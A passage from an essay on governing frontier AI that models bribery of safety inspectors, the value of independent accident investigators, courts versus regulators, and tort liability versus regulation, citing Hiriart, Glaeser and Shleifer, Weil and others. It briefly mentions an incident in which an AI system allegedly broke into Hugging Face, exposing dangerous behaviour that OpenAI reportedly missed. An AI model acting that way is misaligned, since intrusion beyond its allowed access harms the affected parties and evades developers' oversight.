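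1. No accident happens.
2. An accident happens, and the investigation finds nothing.
3. An accident happens, and the investigation uncovers the carelessness.

If one body both inspects and investigates, the company can bribe it in all three cases, because nobody else will discover the deal. A separate investigator who uncovered the carelessness would also expose the bribe, so the company can bribe the inspector only in the first two cases. It therefore has to make each bribe larger, and more of the money is wasted.

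Suppose silence is worth $4 million to a careless company, and an official values a bribe of $b million at $(b − 0.05b²) million. A single body could receive $4 million whatever happened, which it would value at $3.2 million, so the government must offer $3.2 million for an honest report. Now suppose the careless company has a 40% chance of an accident, and a separate investigator would discover the truth after half of all accidents. The company could then pay the inspector only in the 80% of cases where the investigator doesn't discover the truth, so it could offer up to $5 million each time. The inspector would value that payment at $3.75 million, or $3 million on average across all cases, so a reward of $3 million is enough.

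In this model, investigating after an accident is worthwhile only because it makes the earlier inspector harder to bribe. If officials could not be bribed, the investigation would achieve nothing, because the company has no money left to lose. Preventing bribery is therefore a reason to investigate an AI catastrophe independently, even if the developer could never pay for the harm. Hiriart and colleagues find that inspections and later investigations are complements when inspections are not too effective.

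Canada's Department of Transport used to set aviation safety standards, license airlines, run airports and investigate crashes. Because of growing concern about its independence, the government created a separate board to investigate accidents. The US Department of Energy did the opposite and merged two offices that had set safety policy and overseen safety at its nuclear sites. Hiriart and colleagues question that merger.

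The benefit of separation is much smaller when accidents are rare. If the careless company in the example had a 1% chance of an accident, with the same $4 million at stake, a separate investigator would reduce the necessary reward by only about $4,000. A body that acted only after AI catastrophes would therefore do little to keep the regulator honest. It would help more if it also investigated small incidents and near misses.

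The model also assumes that the two bodies do not conspire, and that the inspector expects the investigator to be honest. If the company might bribe both, the government has to pay the investigator as well. For small bribes, Hiriart and colleagues' formula for this case implies that separation is still better only if inspections catch carelessness often enough. If taking care makes accidents ten times rarer, inspections must catch carelessness at least 9% of the time.

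### Courts that defer to the regulator

A court could serve as the second monitor, but only if it examines the evidence itself. In the model, separating the two monitors brings no gain if the second never investigates. A compliance defence could remove the gain in this way if courts accepted the regulator's certificate as proof that a developer had complied.

A court could also accept the approved risk level but check whether the developer met it. In the first worked example, an approved risk of 1% required $40 million of care. If the developer spent only $20 million and a friendly inspector ignored the shortfall, this court would discover the violation. The check would not help if developers had persuaded the regulator to approve 1% when 0.5% was the right level. Hiriart and colleagues do not consider that kind of capture, because the required care in their model is always correct.

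A court can guard against a lax regulatory standard only by deciding for itself how much care was reasonable or by applying strict liability. If it decides for itself, it might still have only the regulator's risk estimates to use. Courts also hear only the cases that victims bring, and a settlement can end the inquiry before a trial. An independent accident board like Canada's can investigate even if no victim sues.

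### Whether courts or regulators are easier to influence

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that courts may be harder to capture than a central agency, because a company would have to influence many courts in different states. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) reach the opposite conclusion in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*. In their model, a company can escape any penalty by spending a fixed amount on, for example, delaying tactics, political pressure or intimidation. Because accidents are rare, damages must be large to deter carelessness, so a company has more reason to spend that amount. A regulator who checks often can deter carelessness with small fines, which are less worth escaping.

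If a $20 million precaution would reduce the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, a regulator with an even chance of catching a company that lacks it could enforce it with a fine of just over $40 million. To have the same effect, damages would have to exceed $1 billion under negligence and $2 billion under strict liability. If the company could defeat either system for $500 million, it would spend that to avoid the damages, but it would obey the regulator because the fine is much smaller than $500 million.

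This result holds only if the company pays for influence once it faces a penalty, for example by dragging out a lawsuit. If it had to pay in advance, it would compare the price with its expected penalty, which is about $20 million under both regulation and negligence. Courts would then be no easier to subvert than regulators. Glaeser and Shleifer describe the spending as an investment made before any accident, which does not fit their comparison well.

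"The Rise of the Regulatory State" uses its model to explain why the United States moved from lawsuits to regulation between 1887 and 1917. Railroads and industrial trusts had become rich enough to buy judges and legislators or to exhaust their opponents in court. The paper cites an estimate that families of workers killed in industrial accidents received eight months' pay on average, and that about 40% received nothing.

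But regulators in the same period were also open to influence. Marginal Revolution's *Regulatory Capture and Judicial Incentives* (2010) quotes an account of how the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to control the railroads, ended up managing their cartel. The post adds that elected judges can have the opposite bias, favouring local plaintiffs over companies from other states. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* concludes that neither courts nor regulators are always preferable, since both can be biased or subverted. The journal version of Glaeser and Shleifer's *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003) is also more cautious, saying that lawsuits "may be" easier to subvert, especially as companies grow.

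The point about size applies to frontier AI, because influencing a court doesn't become a thousand times more expensive when a company becomes a thousand times more valuable. The more likely danger today is lobbying to change the law rather than bribing judges. Van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge that industries have long campaigned for limits on tort claims. Having many courts gives little protection against such lobbying, because a single act of Congress could bind them all.

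### Which tool should lead

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role, while Weil would put it at the centre. Much of their disagreement is about factual questions, and both would combine liability with regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep liability even after strong regulation was in place, partly because it gives companies another reason to obey rules when regulators have trouble detecting violations. Weil accepts that governments may need to regulate the publication of model weights directly and to help protect models from foreign governments' hackers.

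One question is whether smaller accidents will give warning of a catastrophe. Weil's proposal for punitive damages depends on such warnings. The break-in at Hugging Face gives it some support, because it exposed dangerous behaviour without causing a catastrophe. But OpenAI allegedly did not notice the attack, so a developer may miss a warning even when it comes from its own system.

Weil trusts juries more than regulators to judge the risk, because juries decide after the system has failed. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that courts can adapt to new technology case by case, but they worry more than Weil does about how slowly lawsuits make law. The legislation Weil wants would make the rules clear sooner, but a jury would still need experts to explain the developer's evidence.

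The value of regulation also depends on whether anyone knows which precautions to require. Weil thinks regulation would add little where good precautions exist, because liable developers would mostly adopt them anyway. This is plausible for accidents whose damages developers can pay, but not for catastrophes. Where good precautions do not yet exist, a regulator can still require investigation or refuse permission to release a system.

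The answer also depends on how dangerous the systems have become. In May 2024, Ramakrishnan and two co-authors gave tort law a secondary role. That September, he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the government should build on tort law because detailed regulation might be premature, since safety research was still young and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. In 2026, he writes that the research is still young but those capabilities are now emerging, and he calls regulation before harm occurs an urgent need.
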